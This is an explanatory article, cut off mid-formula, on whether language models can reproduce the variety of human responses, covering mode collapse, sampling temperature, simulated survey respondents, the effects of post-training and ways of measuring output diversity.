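# Can language models reproduce the range of human behaviour, and can prompts reach its unusual parts?

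## How a language model comes to give varied answers

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models by fitting them to an enormous body of writing by millions of people with different opinions, senses of humour and lives. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can reproduce the range of ways in which people think and act, and whether the right prompt (the text a user gives the model) can draw out the unusual parts of that range. Social scientists would like to try out surveys on simulated respondents. Companies would like to test products on simulated customers, including unusual ones, and people looking for ideas would like ones that other users won't also get.

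Plain requests bring out little of that range. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), researchers repeatedly asked OpenAI's chatbot for a joke. Of the 1,008 jokes they got, 917 were the same 25 with small changes of wording. Newer models also repeat themselves. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories from four models with requests as bare as "Write a story". Half the stories had a lighthouse and a quarter had a character called Elias. Researchers call this concentration on a few answers mode collapse.

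The name "Elias" appears 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times per million in the contemporary English novels that Hamilton and Mimno checked. So the models' stories don't just repeat whatever is common in human writing.

### From probabilities to text

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

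$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and it is why two people who type the same request can get different answers. A difference in an early token can change the rest of the answer. For example, after "Time is a", the token "river" leads to a sentence about currents, while "thief" leads to one about stealing.

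The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each of those depends on the prompt and on every token already drawn. Adding a sentence to the prompt therefore changes the probabilities of every token, so a few words at the start of a request can alter an entire story.

Changing the condition does not necessarily make the answers more varied, though. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for a random whole number from 1 to 100. In 200 separate calls, it answered 42 78% of the time. When they added "Do not pick 42", the model answered 37 in 52% of calls. The added instruction moved the peak and lowered it, but the answers were still far from evenly spread over the hundred numbers.

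The answers also depend on whether the requests share a conversation. A new conversation starts from the prompt alone (unless the product adds some memory of earlier chats), so it contains no record of the jokes the model produced in other conversations. Within one conversation, the earlier jokes are part of the text so far, and they change the probabilities of the next one.

### Temperature

The best-known setting for variety is the temperature, $T$. The software divides every logit by $T$ before it applies softmax; *Before and After Temperature* (2026) sets out the two distributions, softmax$(z)$ and softmax$(z/T)$, side by side. Since $e^{z/T}$ equals $(e^{z})^{1/T}$, this amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one again:

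$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to the request for a metaphor, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%.

| Temperature | river | thief | weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 25.7% | 14.9% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token each time. Even then, answers can vary slightly, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. The table is exact only when each answer is a single token, because in a longer answer temperature acts on every token in turn.

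The formula also shows that temperature never changes the order of the tokens, so "river" remains the most probable at every setting. Raising the temperature makes all unlikely tokens more probable, whether they are apt or absurd. Even at a temperature of 1, according to *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026), sampling sometimes picks a token of very low probability and the text degenerates. A common way to prevent this is top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. In Google Cloud's example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and setting top-p to 0.5 keeps only the first two. Top-p therefore reduces nonsense by excluding rare tokens, including some that would have begun good answers.

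When a model favours one token strongly enough, no permitted temperature will make its answers vary much. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between answers with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. On some of these tasks, the top token's logit was 14 higher than the runner-up's, which means odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the interface accepts a maximum of 2, at which the odds are still about 1,100 to one.

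Some of the strongest current models no longer offer this setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit both. Users who want different answers from these models have to rely mainly on the prompt.

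All the models mentioned so far are assistants or reasoning models, and each began as what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a base model. A base model is the result of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict the next token of a vast collection of text. It continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with four more, as if the first came from a quiz sheet. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In the usual order, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes, developers first train the model to imitate good answers. Next they train it on comparisons between answers, ranked by people or by a smaller model that predicts people's preferences, and then on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. The assistant still produces text one token at a time, as the base model did, but post-training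 has changed the probabilities of the tokens.

### A space of behaviours

We can call an answer unusual only by comparing it with other possible answers. The behaviour space of a task is the set of possible responses to it, pictured as points, with more similar responses closer together.

A person's answers to a questionnaire can be plotted as a point. Suppose a questionnaire measures two traits, sociability and thrift, with three statements for each and agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who marks 4, 5 and 3 on sociability averages 4, and marks of 1, 2 and 3 on thrift average 2. That person is the point (4, 2) in a square whose sides run from 1 to 5. A thousand people make a cloud, probably thick in the middle and thin towards the corners. Near the corner (1, 1) there might be a single recluse who gives all his money away. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026),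 a Google DeepMind paper, uses this method to see where simulated people fall, usually with two or three traits per questionnaire.

If a model fills in the questionnaire a hundred times and nearly all its points fall around (4, 4), that cluster is its typical answer. The tails are the thinly populated regions, which contain rare but possible human responses, such as our recluse's.

The same picture applies to requests for a metaphor, although they have no ready-made axes. In the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, "river" is the typical one. A sculptor appears in 18.4% of answers, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (some answers offered several comparisons, so the shares overlap), and 23 further comparisons appear in fewer than seven answers each. An earlier study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), had described the responses to nearly the same request as two clusters, river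 and weaver, but Schaeffer and colleagues found the weaver in only 3.3% of the responses they re-examined from that study. The range of answers matters for prompting because models that could produce only two ideas would need new training to produce a third, whereas an idea that already appears occasionally only has to become more likely. The tail is thinner than it looks, however, because most of it comes from five models that tended to offer several metaphors in one reply. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1%.

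A model's typical answer can also differ from the typical human answer. A lighthouse keeper called Elias is rare in human fiction but typical of the models' stories. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one below the opponent's. The language models in the experiment almost always picked 19 or 20, while people's choices spread much more widely, with a median of 17. Spreading the models' answers a little around 19 would have made them more varied, but they would still have centred on too high a number.

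### What a simulation can get right or wrong

Writers usually say the models lack "diversity", but they use the word to mean several different things. An invented example distinguishes these meanings. A town council asks the town's 100 residents how to pay for a new bridge. Seventy want a tax, 28 want a toll, and two want no bridge because they think the ferry is good enough. A model then plays the residents, and the table shows four possible results.

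| Simulated town | Tax | Toll | No bridge | Lottery | Varied? | Right proportions? | Every real view present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, one invented view | 34 | 33 | 0 | 33 | yes | no | no |
| Rare view lost | 71 | 29 | 0 | 0 | somewhat | nearly | no |
| Rare view inflated | 34 | 33 | 33 | 0 | yes | no | yes |
| Same answer from all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |

Varied output requires only that the answers differ. That is often enough for finding ideas. For example, a council that wants suggestions for funding may welcome the idea of a lottery even though none of its residents thought of it.

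Density matching aims to make each kind of response as common among simulated people as among real ones. Survey researchers need this because they estimate public opinion from the proportions of different replies. In what Jang and colleagues call silicon sampling, a researcher gives the model a description of a person, treats each reply as one random draw from the answers such a person might give, and adds up the replies over many descriptions. Anthis and colleagues define diversity in this sense, as how closely a simulation matches the variation in the population it simulates. By that standard, the town with 71 votes for a tax and 29 for a toll is very good, even though it leaves out the people who like the ferry. Only two answers in a hundred are wrong, an error a pollster would readily accept.

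Support coverage is the goal of producing every kind of human response at least once, however rare. Paglieri and colleagues argue for it because unusual users often expose a product's failures. In a trial with an imaginary food-delivery app, their simulated customers included older people who needed to order by landline and flat-sharers without fridge space for a week of meals. Developers can discover the problem from one such complaint, regardless of how many customers share it.

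A small sample can miss a rare view even when the simulation gives every view its true probability. If each simulated resident has a 2% chance of preferring the ferry, the chance that nobody does in 100 independent draws is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. With 25 draws, the number of simulated people that Paglieri and colleagues generate per questionnaire during their search, it is about 60%. Someone who wants to be sure of including rare people in a small group therefore has to put them there deliberately, which makes them too common. Resampling cannot restore a missing view, but Paglieri and colleagues point out that it can make a population that covers everything fit any target proportions. For example, the town with 33 opponents of the bridge can become 70, 28 and 2, provided somebody knows the true figures.

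A stricter goal is to predict what a given individual will say. Matching the counts of 70, 28 and 2 is then not enough, because the simulation must also identify which two residents prefer the ferry. If it had the counts exactly right but assigned the answers to residents at random, it would match about 57 of the 100 on average ($0.70^2 + 0.28^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.57$). Anthis and colleagues cite a project by Park and others that attempted this with 1,052 real people, giving the model a transcript of a long interview with each. The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This is a sensible baseline because people do not always answer a survey the same way twice.

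A model that matched every resident would also get the proportions and the rare views right, but a high individual hit rate guarantees neither. The simulation that answers "tax" for everyone matches 70 residents out of 100. It scores higher than the simulation with perfect proportions by leaving out everyone who disagreed.

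## Three views on whether models hold the human range

Suppose a model plays the council's 100 residents and none of them mentions the ferry. We call the three common explanations the conditioning, narrowing and pooling views. On the conditioning view, the model may be able to mention the ferry, but nothing in the prompt made that likely. On the narrowing view, the base model learned how such residents talk, but post-training made that talk rare. On the pooling view, the problem is asking one model to stand in for 100 people, whose answers vary because each of them knows and cares about different things. Some researchers accept parts of all three.

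### The conditioning view

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) offered an early defence in *Out of One, Many*, which used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate American survey respondents. They argued that a model has many biases, for and against the same groups, because it learned from people who had them. Most writers on algorithmic bias had treated bias as a single property of a whole model. Argyle and colleagues assume that a model's text comes from a combination of many distributions, and that the right context selects among them.

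Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, supplied the reasoning that makes this plausible. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many kinds of people wrote the training text, and they differ in what they believe and want.
2. The person who wrote the beginning of a document usually wrote the rest of it too.
3. To predict the rest well, a model must therefore infer from the beginning what kind of author it is continuing.
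4. So a model that predicts well holds a different distribution for each kind of author, and a prompt is evidence about which one applies.

Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so the model can't rely on what most people write about rutabagas. To continue the text plausibly, it has to estimate what else a person with that belief would think. If models can make such estimates, they can reach some unusual parts of the human range that the training text barely covers.

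The argument has a standard mathematical form. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the continuation and $k$ for a kind of author:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid k, x)\, p(k \mid x), \qquad p(k \mid x) \propto p(x \mid k)\, p(k)$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each kind of author would write next, weighted by how probable that kind is given the prompt. That weight depends on how common the kind is, $p(k)$, and how likely such authors are to have written the prompt, $p(x \mid k)$. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) replaced Andreas's authors with hidden document themes. For a simplified model of text, they proved conditions under which a predictor picks up the theme shared by the examples in a prompt, even though a list of examples looks unlike its training documents. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual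 Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses the same structure, in which a model acquires concepts in pre-training and a prompt evokes some of them.

An invented example shows how much a prompt has to contain. Suppose 1% of authors distrust banks and keep their savings at home. In the relevant kind of text, 40% of them mention paying for a car in cash, compared with 2% of other authors, so the cue is 20 times as likely to appear when the author distrusts banks. Among 10,000 authors, 100 distrust banks, and 40 of those mention paying in cash. Of the other 9,900, 198 mention it. The chance that a text with this cue comes from someone who distrusts banks is therefore 40 in 238, or about 17%.

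Suppose we add a second cue that is also 20 times as common among the rare kind of author, such as a refusal to carry loyalty cards. If the two cues are independent within each kind of author, 16 of the 40 rare authors and about 4 of the 198 others remain, and the probability that the author is the rare kind rises to about 80%. Suppose also that the next line is a question about where to keep $5,000, and that 90% of people who distrust banks would answer "at home", compared with 5% of everyone else.

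| Cues in the prompt | Probability that the author distrusts banks | Probability of the answer "at home" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 6% |
| One | 17% | 19% |
| Two | 80% | 73% |
| Three | 99% | 89% |

Even with one strong cue, the typical answer remains much more likely. A prompt can therefore fail to bring out a rare kind of person even when the model represents that kind perfectly. Rarer kinds need more cues. For a kind that makes up one author in 10,000, two cues of the same strength raise the probability to 4%, three to 44% and four to 94%. The cues must also carry separate information. If everyone who pays for cars in cash also refuses loyalty cards, mentioning the cards leaves the probability at 17%.

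After a short prompt, many kinds of author usually remain possible. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. When a model plays, the object isn't fixed at the start, and at any point there is a set of objects that fit the answers so far. In the same way, a set of roles fits the text so far, and every further sentence rules some out. The model writes some of those sentences itself, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different roles.

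Argyle and colleagues also addressed the worry that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample. They gave the model descriptions of voters taken from respondents to the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys of US voters. To see how this can help, suppose young people wrote 80% of the training text and 70% of them support a party, while only 30% of older people do. Without any description of the voter, the model would put support at 62%. If the real electorate is 40% young, the right figure is 46%. A researcher can get that figure by giving the model descriptions of voters in the electorate's proportions, provided that the model is right about the level of support in each group.

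They caution that being able to sample from a group's distribution in the model doesn't guarantee that the distribution matches the real group, so researchers have to check the match for each subject and population. They also say their assumption does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

Anthis and colleagues are more hesitant supporters. They think simulation can succeed, but they attribute the sameness of models' answers partly to next-token prediction itself and partly to post-training. They also worry about "alienness", meaning that a model may match people's answers through processes quite unlike human ones. Such a model could do well on familiar surveys and then go wrong in a new situation. They think researchers can solve these problems, and that theoretical arguments alone can't settle the matter.

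### The narrowing view

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, prejudices and odd preferences. Post-training rewards answers that raters like or that a program can verify as correct. Where people would typically answer differently, post-training moves the model away from human behaviour. An assistant should therefore reproduce human behaviour less accurately than the base model it came from.

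Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) defend this conclusion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They suggest that base models may capture the rules of thumb people use in reasoning, and that training for correct reasoning then overwrites them. In a simulated class of ten-year-olds multiplying 17 by 24, for example, some should get 408, but one might forget to carry a digit, and another might multiply by 4 and stop at 68. Training a model to answer 408 more reliably makes it harder to get each wrong answer as often as real children give it. Binz and colleagues describe this loss as a form of "alignment tax", a term for the loss during post-training of abilities a model gained in pre-training.

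In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) focus more on variety than on errors. They argue that there may be a trade-off between aligning a model with human values and preserving the differences in how people understand things. Neither they nor Binz and colleagues think post-training explains everything or is always harmful. Murthy and colleagues find that models fall short of human diversity with or without alignment, and Binz and colleagues argue that further training on people's choices can bring a model closer to human behaviour.

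The narrowing view leaves open exactly what post-training changes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, argues that a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, in pre-training. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would reply that way. The post combines the conditioning view of pre-training with a narrowing view of post-training.

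Post-training could change $p(k)$, the starting probability of each kind of speaker in the earlier formula. If it made the person who distrusts banks a thousand times rarer, down to one in 100,000, two cues would raise that person's probability to only 0.4%, instead of 80%. But five cues would still raise it to 97%, so a user could recover the lost behaviour by putting enough cues in the prompt.

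Post-training could also change what each kind of speaker would say, $p(y \mid k, x)$. If the simulated person who distrusts banks now answers "at home" 10% of the time instead of 90%, adding cues won't help, because even complete certainty about the speaker yields that answer only 10% of the time. Marks and colleagues lean towards the view that post-training changes which character appears and leaves the model's underlying concepts mostly intact, although they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

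The narrowing view gives researchers a reason to use base models, but these are hard to use in practice. Anthis and colleagues point out that a base model may continue an online survey as a web page or as the appendix to a research paper, without ever answering as a respondent. This can happen because the prompt is evidence about the kind of document as well as the kind of person, and most surveys on the web are blank. Developers also withhold the base versions of most leading models.

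### The pooling view

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, begin by explaining why a crowd's ideas vary. Each person knows only a tiny and peculiar part of what humanity knows, so people in a group draw on different knowledge and produce a wide range of ideas. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that plans routes around seasonal migrations, while a software engineer who prefers to sit might propose an app that turns workouts into a game.

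Developers, by contrast, fit a single model to everyone's text, and in post-training they combine many raters' preferences into one signal. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model loses what they call knowledge partitioning, the division of knowledge among separate minds. Unlike a hundred people, a hundred sessions with one model all draw on the same body of knowledge. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) likewise argues that simulated participants in psychology experiments share the same foundational knowledge if they all come from one model.

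On this view, a person's ignorance is useful. The birdwatcher thinks of migration partly because she has never heard of most other things a fitness product might do. Her ignorance may make her repeat herself if she has to come up with ten ideas, but it also makes her ideas different from the engineer's. A model playing her doesn't share that ignorance, because it was also trained on what the engineer wrote.

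Murthy and colleagues distinguish between heterogeneous and homogeneous populations. Suppose researchers ask the residents of two towns which colour goes with the word "fame", and then ask them again later. In the first town, half the residents always say gold and half always say red, so people always agree with themselves but agree with a stranger only about half the time. In the second, every resident picks gold or red at random each time, so people agree with themselves no more often than with anyone else. The totals are the same in both towns, but Murthy and colleagues would call the first population heterogeneous and the second homogeneous. A hundred fresh sessions with an identical prompt necessarily resemble the second town, because every answer is a draw from the same distribution. They can match the human proportions exactly without representing distinct individuals.

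In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give two reasons to doubt that describing a different person in each prompt would solve this. The first is that models may misportray groups. Online text rarely records who wrote it, so when a text names a group, its author may well be an outsider. A prompt that names the group may then elicit what outsiders think its members are like. Wang and colleagues quote a reply about immigration that a model gave as a person with impaired vision, which began by noting that such a person might be unable to observe the border visually.

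The earlier arithmetic strengthens this objection. Suppose 10,000 authors each write one text, and 100 of the authors are blind. The phrase "blind person" appears in 20% of the blind authors' texts and 4% of the sighted authors' texts. Although blind authors use the phrase five times as often, sighted authors wrote 396 of the 416 texts that contain it, or 95%, because there are so many more of them.

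How far the objection applies depends on the wording of the prompt. Few sighted people write "I have been blind since birth" outside fiction, so that sentence is much better evidence of a blind author. Argyle and colleagues wrote their descriptions in the first person like this. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest replacing some group labels with names, which appear with an author's text more often than labels do. Anthis and colleagues prefer to supply long interviews, or messages and posts that the person wrote.

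The other reason is flattening. Wang and colleagues argue that training rewards more likely text and so erases differences within a group, such as those between Black women and white women. They limit both arguments to models trained to maximise the likelihood of online text, which excludes, for example, models trained on a new collection of text that records each author's identity.

Wang and colleagues also object to some simulations for reasons that greater accuracy wouldn't fully remove. Outsiders have often spoken for disabled people and other marginalised groups instead of asking them, and a company that replaces such participants with a model continues the habit. But they accept that there may be reasons to use simulated people in a pilot study, or where the material would distress real participants.

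### Whether a pooled model can keep people apart

Defenders of the conditioning view have a good argument that pooling text does not destroy the differences between its authors. Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by three equally common kinds of author. Some believe one set of claims, A, some believe another, B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each author writes whole articles alone, and no article has a byline. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a model that learns to predict it well will not make every article incoherent, because the early claims in an article reveal which kind of author is writing.

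Suppose the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. A single claim from A rules out the authors who believe only B. An author who believes everything would pick a claim from A half the time, so the author is now twice as likely to believe only A as to believe everything. These odds double with each further claim from A. After five in a row they are 32 to 1, a 97% probability that the author believes only A. The model has therefore recovered the partition from unlabelled text.

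Pooling by itself doesn't make answers alike either. If the town's writers split 70, 28 and 2 percent over the bridge, a model that has learned those proportions will give roughly the same split over many separate draws. Deng and colleagues say that sampling from the pooled distribution produces central tendencies, but this requires a further cause, such as post-training that favours the most common answers.

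The flattening argument needs a similar correction. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the training text. If people say yes 70% of the time, a model that puts the probability at 70% has a cross-entropy of 0.61, whereas one that puts it at 99% has a cross-entropy of 1.39. Exaggerating the majority therefore increases the cross-entropy, and an ideal learner would keep every subgroup's differences.

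Real models are not ideal learners, however, and small groups contribute little to the average penalty. Suppose 1% of the text comes from a subgroup whose members say yes only 30% of the time. A model that predicts the overall average for everyone has a penalty of about 0.614 instead of 0.611, which is half a percent worse. A model with limited capacity may gain more by improving elsewhere. People in the tails are therefore most at risk of flattening.

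The encyclopedia is also a much easier case than the internet, because it has only three kinds of author, each with thousands of articles, and their beliefs are simple lists. Andreas claims only that real models sometimes make approximate, partial inferences about authors. The example shows that a model trained on pooled text can distinguish between authors, but not how well any real model does so.

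Deng and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that a persona is a "sampling cue" that leads the model to a remote region of its knowledge and so restores some of the partition. They predict that descriptions of ordinary people will do this better than names like Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, because texts that mention one celebrated innovator tend to mention the others.

The pooling argument is still right that somebody has to supply the differences. People in a crowd already differ from one another, but a thousand users who type the same bare request to the same model all sample from one distribution. A short description also leaves out most of what distinguishes a person. "A birdwatcher" yields something like an average over birdwatchers, who differ in many ways that the description doesn't mention.

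### What would settle the disagreement

Some of the dispute comes from different goals. Argyle and colleagues want the right proportions, Binz and colleagues test predictions of individual responses, and Deng and colleagues want varied ideas, so all three could be right about the same model. But the views also depend on different factual assumptions.

The conditioning view requires the training text to contain the relevant behaviour, or at least enough for the model to infer it, because no prompt can select a distribution that the model had no way to learn. The formula sums over kinds of author, and people who write very little have hardly any weight in that sum. Much of what people do is also never written down.

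The conditioning and narrowing views differ mainly on whether post-training changes which speakers are likely or what those speakers say. Researchers can test this by giving an assistant more and more evidence about the person it should play and comparing its answers with those of the base model it was made from. If the answers approach the base model's, the range was still there. If they level off far from the base model's, better prompts of that kind won't help.

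To check for misportrayal, researchers can compare a model's simulated answers with answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating them. The simulation can resemble either set, and checking only that its answers change when the description changes does not show which.

The pooling view raises the hardest question, which is whether simulated people differ from one another in the ways that real people do. Accurate averages are not evidence that they do, since the town whose residents pick colours at random has accurate averages too. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that researchers usually compare models with average human performance, and that findings on persona prompts conflict. A proper test has to ask the same simulated person several questions. It must check whether the woman who distrusts banks also answers questions about thrift, technology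 and government as such people do, and whether she is still recognisably different from others who distrust banks.

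## How the diversity of model outputs is measured

To check whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do, researchers need to measure how much a set of answers varies. Dozens of measures exist, and the choice can change the result. One model may look more varied than another when a program compares the wording of their answers, but less varied when a person compares the ideas.

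Diversity is hard to measure partly because it has several components. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish variety (the number of kinds of answer), balance (how evenly the answers fall into those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are). In the council example, adding a lottery to the tax and the toll raises variety, an even split between tax and toll has more balance than a split of 98 to 2, and a tax, a toll and no bridge have more disparity than three rates of tax. Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested 21 measures and found none that responded to one component alone, so a single score usually mixes them.

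### Wording

The oldest measures count words. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words, and distinct-$n$ is the share of n-grams that are different:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

Suppose a model advises the council "Let drivers pay", "Charge each car" and "Make motorists contribute". All nine words are different, so distinct-1 is 1, although the three answers mean much the same. "Fund it by tax", "Fund it by toll" and "Fund it by lottery" are three separate ideas, but their 12 words include only six different ones, so distinct-1 is 0.5.

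Self-BLEU measures how much each answer's n-grams overlap with those of the other answers, so a high score means low diversity. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses a quicker method, the compression ratio, which is the text's original length divided by its compressed length. Programs such as gzip shorten text by removing repetition, so more repetitive text has a higher ratio. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) finds that compression captures much the same information as the slower overlap scores. It recommends reporting the compression ratio, Self-BLEU and the repetition of long n-grams together. These measures detect stock phrases well.

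Word-level scores are poor at detecting when differently worded texts repeat the same idea. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of differently worded replies to the same line. In some sets the replies also differed in meaning. For the line "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", the replies in one set ranged from "Pretty much everything" to asking why the speaker cared, while all five replies in another meant "not much". Human judges could tell the two kinds of set apart, but distinct-$n$ largely failed to. Word-level scores did follow the temperature setting closely, so Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's answers and has less effect on their meaning.

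### Distance between embeddings

Researchers who care about meaning often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The most common diversity score is the average distance over all pairs of answers, where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$:

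$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - s_{ij})$$

However, embeddings also respond to wording. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people both suggested eating more fruit. One wrote about fruit and vegetables strengthening the body, the other listed apples, oranges, bananas and cherries, and the similarity between their answers was only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Because people word the same idea in many ways and models word different ideas similarly, embeddings exaggerate how much more diverse people are than models. When Deng and colleagues compared people with a model that had no special prompt, the gap was two to three times as large with an embedding measure as with measures based on categories of ideas, though the measures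 ranked the groups in the same order.

Averaging can also hide many duplicates when a few answers are very different. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, describe a program for inventing molecules that produced clusters of identical or nearly identical ones. It ranked among the most diverse programs by average dissimilarity because molecules from different clusters had little in common. The average also rises more slowly as variety grows. If a large set contains $m$ equally common kinds of answer with nothing in common, the average distance is about $1 - 1/m$. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 10 to 20 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95.

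Su and colleagues tested measures by building sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which they changed only the variety, the balance or the disparity. A good measure should rank the sets correctly by diversity. Average distance did reasonably well on simulated points but only about half as well on real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings in a network, did best overall. But some results changed with a different embedding model, and one trained to recognise writing style couldn't rank the sets by topic at all. They tested only whether the order was right, so a score twice as high doesn't necessarily mean twice the diversity.

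### Effective numbers

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species. A wood with 99 sparrows and one kingfisher has two species, but most people would call it less diverse than a wood with 50 of each. An effective number is the number of equally common kinds that would be just as diverse. Ecologists use a family of these, the Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

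Here $p_i$ is the share of kind $i$, and $q$ determines how much common kinds count. At $q = 0$ the formula simply counts the kinds. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, which gives 1.06 for the sparrows and the kingfisher. At $q = 2$ it is the inverse Simpson index:

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this index in *The Chameleon's Limit* for questionnaires with a scale from 1 to 5. If 84% of simulated people choose one option and 8% choose each of two others, the index is $1/(0.84^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.08^2) = 1/0.718$, or about 1.4 effective options. One model in their study answered a personality questionnaire roughly this way, whereas people used an average of 3.7 options per question.

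Applied to the town of 100 residents and its simulations, the Hill numbers give quite different impressions of what went wrong.

| Town | Kinds ($q=0$) | Effective kinds ($q=1$) | Effective kinds ($q=2$) | Answers that must change to match the real town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0% |
| Rare view lost | 2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Even split, one invented view | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 38% |
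| Rare view inflated | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 36% |
| Same answer from all | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30% |

Losing the people who like the ferry removes a third of the kinds, but it lowers the inverse Simpson index by only about 3%. Researchers interested in the tails should therefore be wary of measures that give common answers more weight. The simulation with an invented lottery has a higher effective number than the real town, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a simulation is more human-like.

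The last column is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists it among several distances that researchers use to compare human and simulated answers. Such distances suit density matching, where the goal is to get the proportions right. By total variation, the town where everyone wants a tax is closer to the real town than the one that includes every real view in equal numbers.

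Other distances penalise mistakes differently. KL divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ is the human share and $q_i$ the simulated share. It becomes infinite if the simulation never gives an answer that some people give, such as the missing ferry view, which total variation counts as a 2% error. Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the answers are. On a scale from 1 to 5, it counts answering 4 instead of 5 as a smaller error than answering 1 instead of 5.

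Hill numbers need ready-made kinds, which jokes and product ideas don't have. The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng needs only a similarity for each pair of answers. Put the similarities of $n$ answers in an $n \times n$ table $K$, divide every entry by $n$, and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$. These are non-negative numbers that add up to one, and each is roughly the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. The score is

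$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

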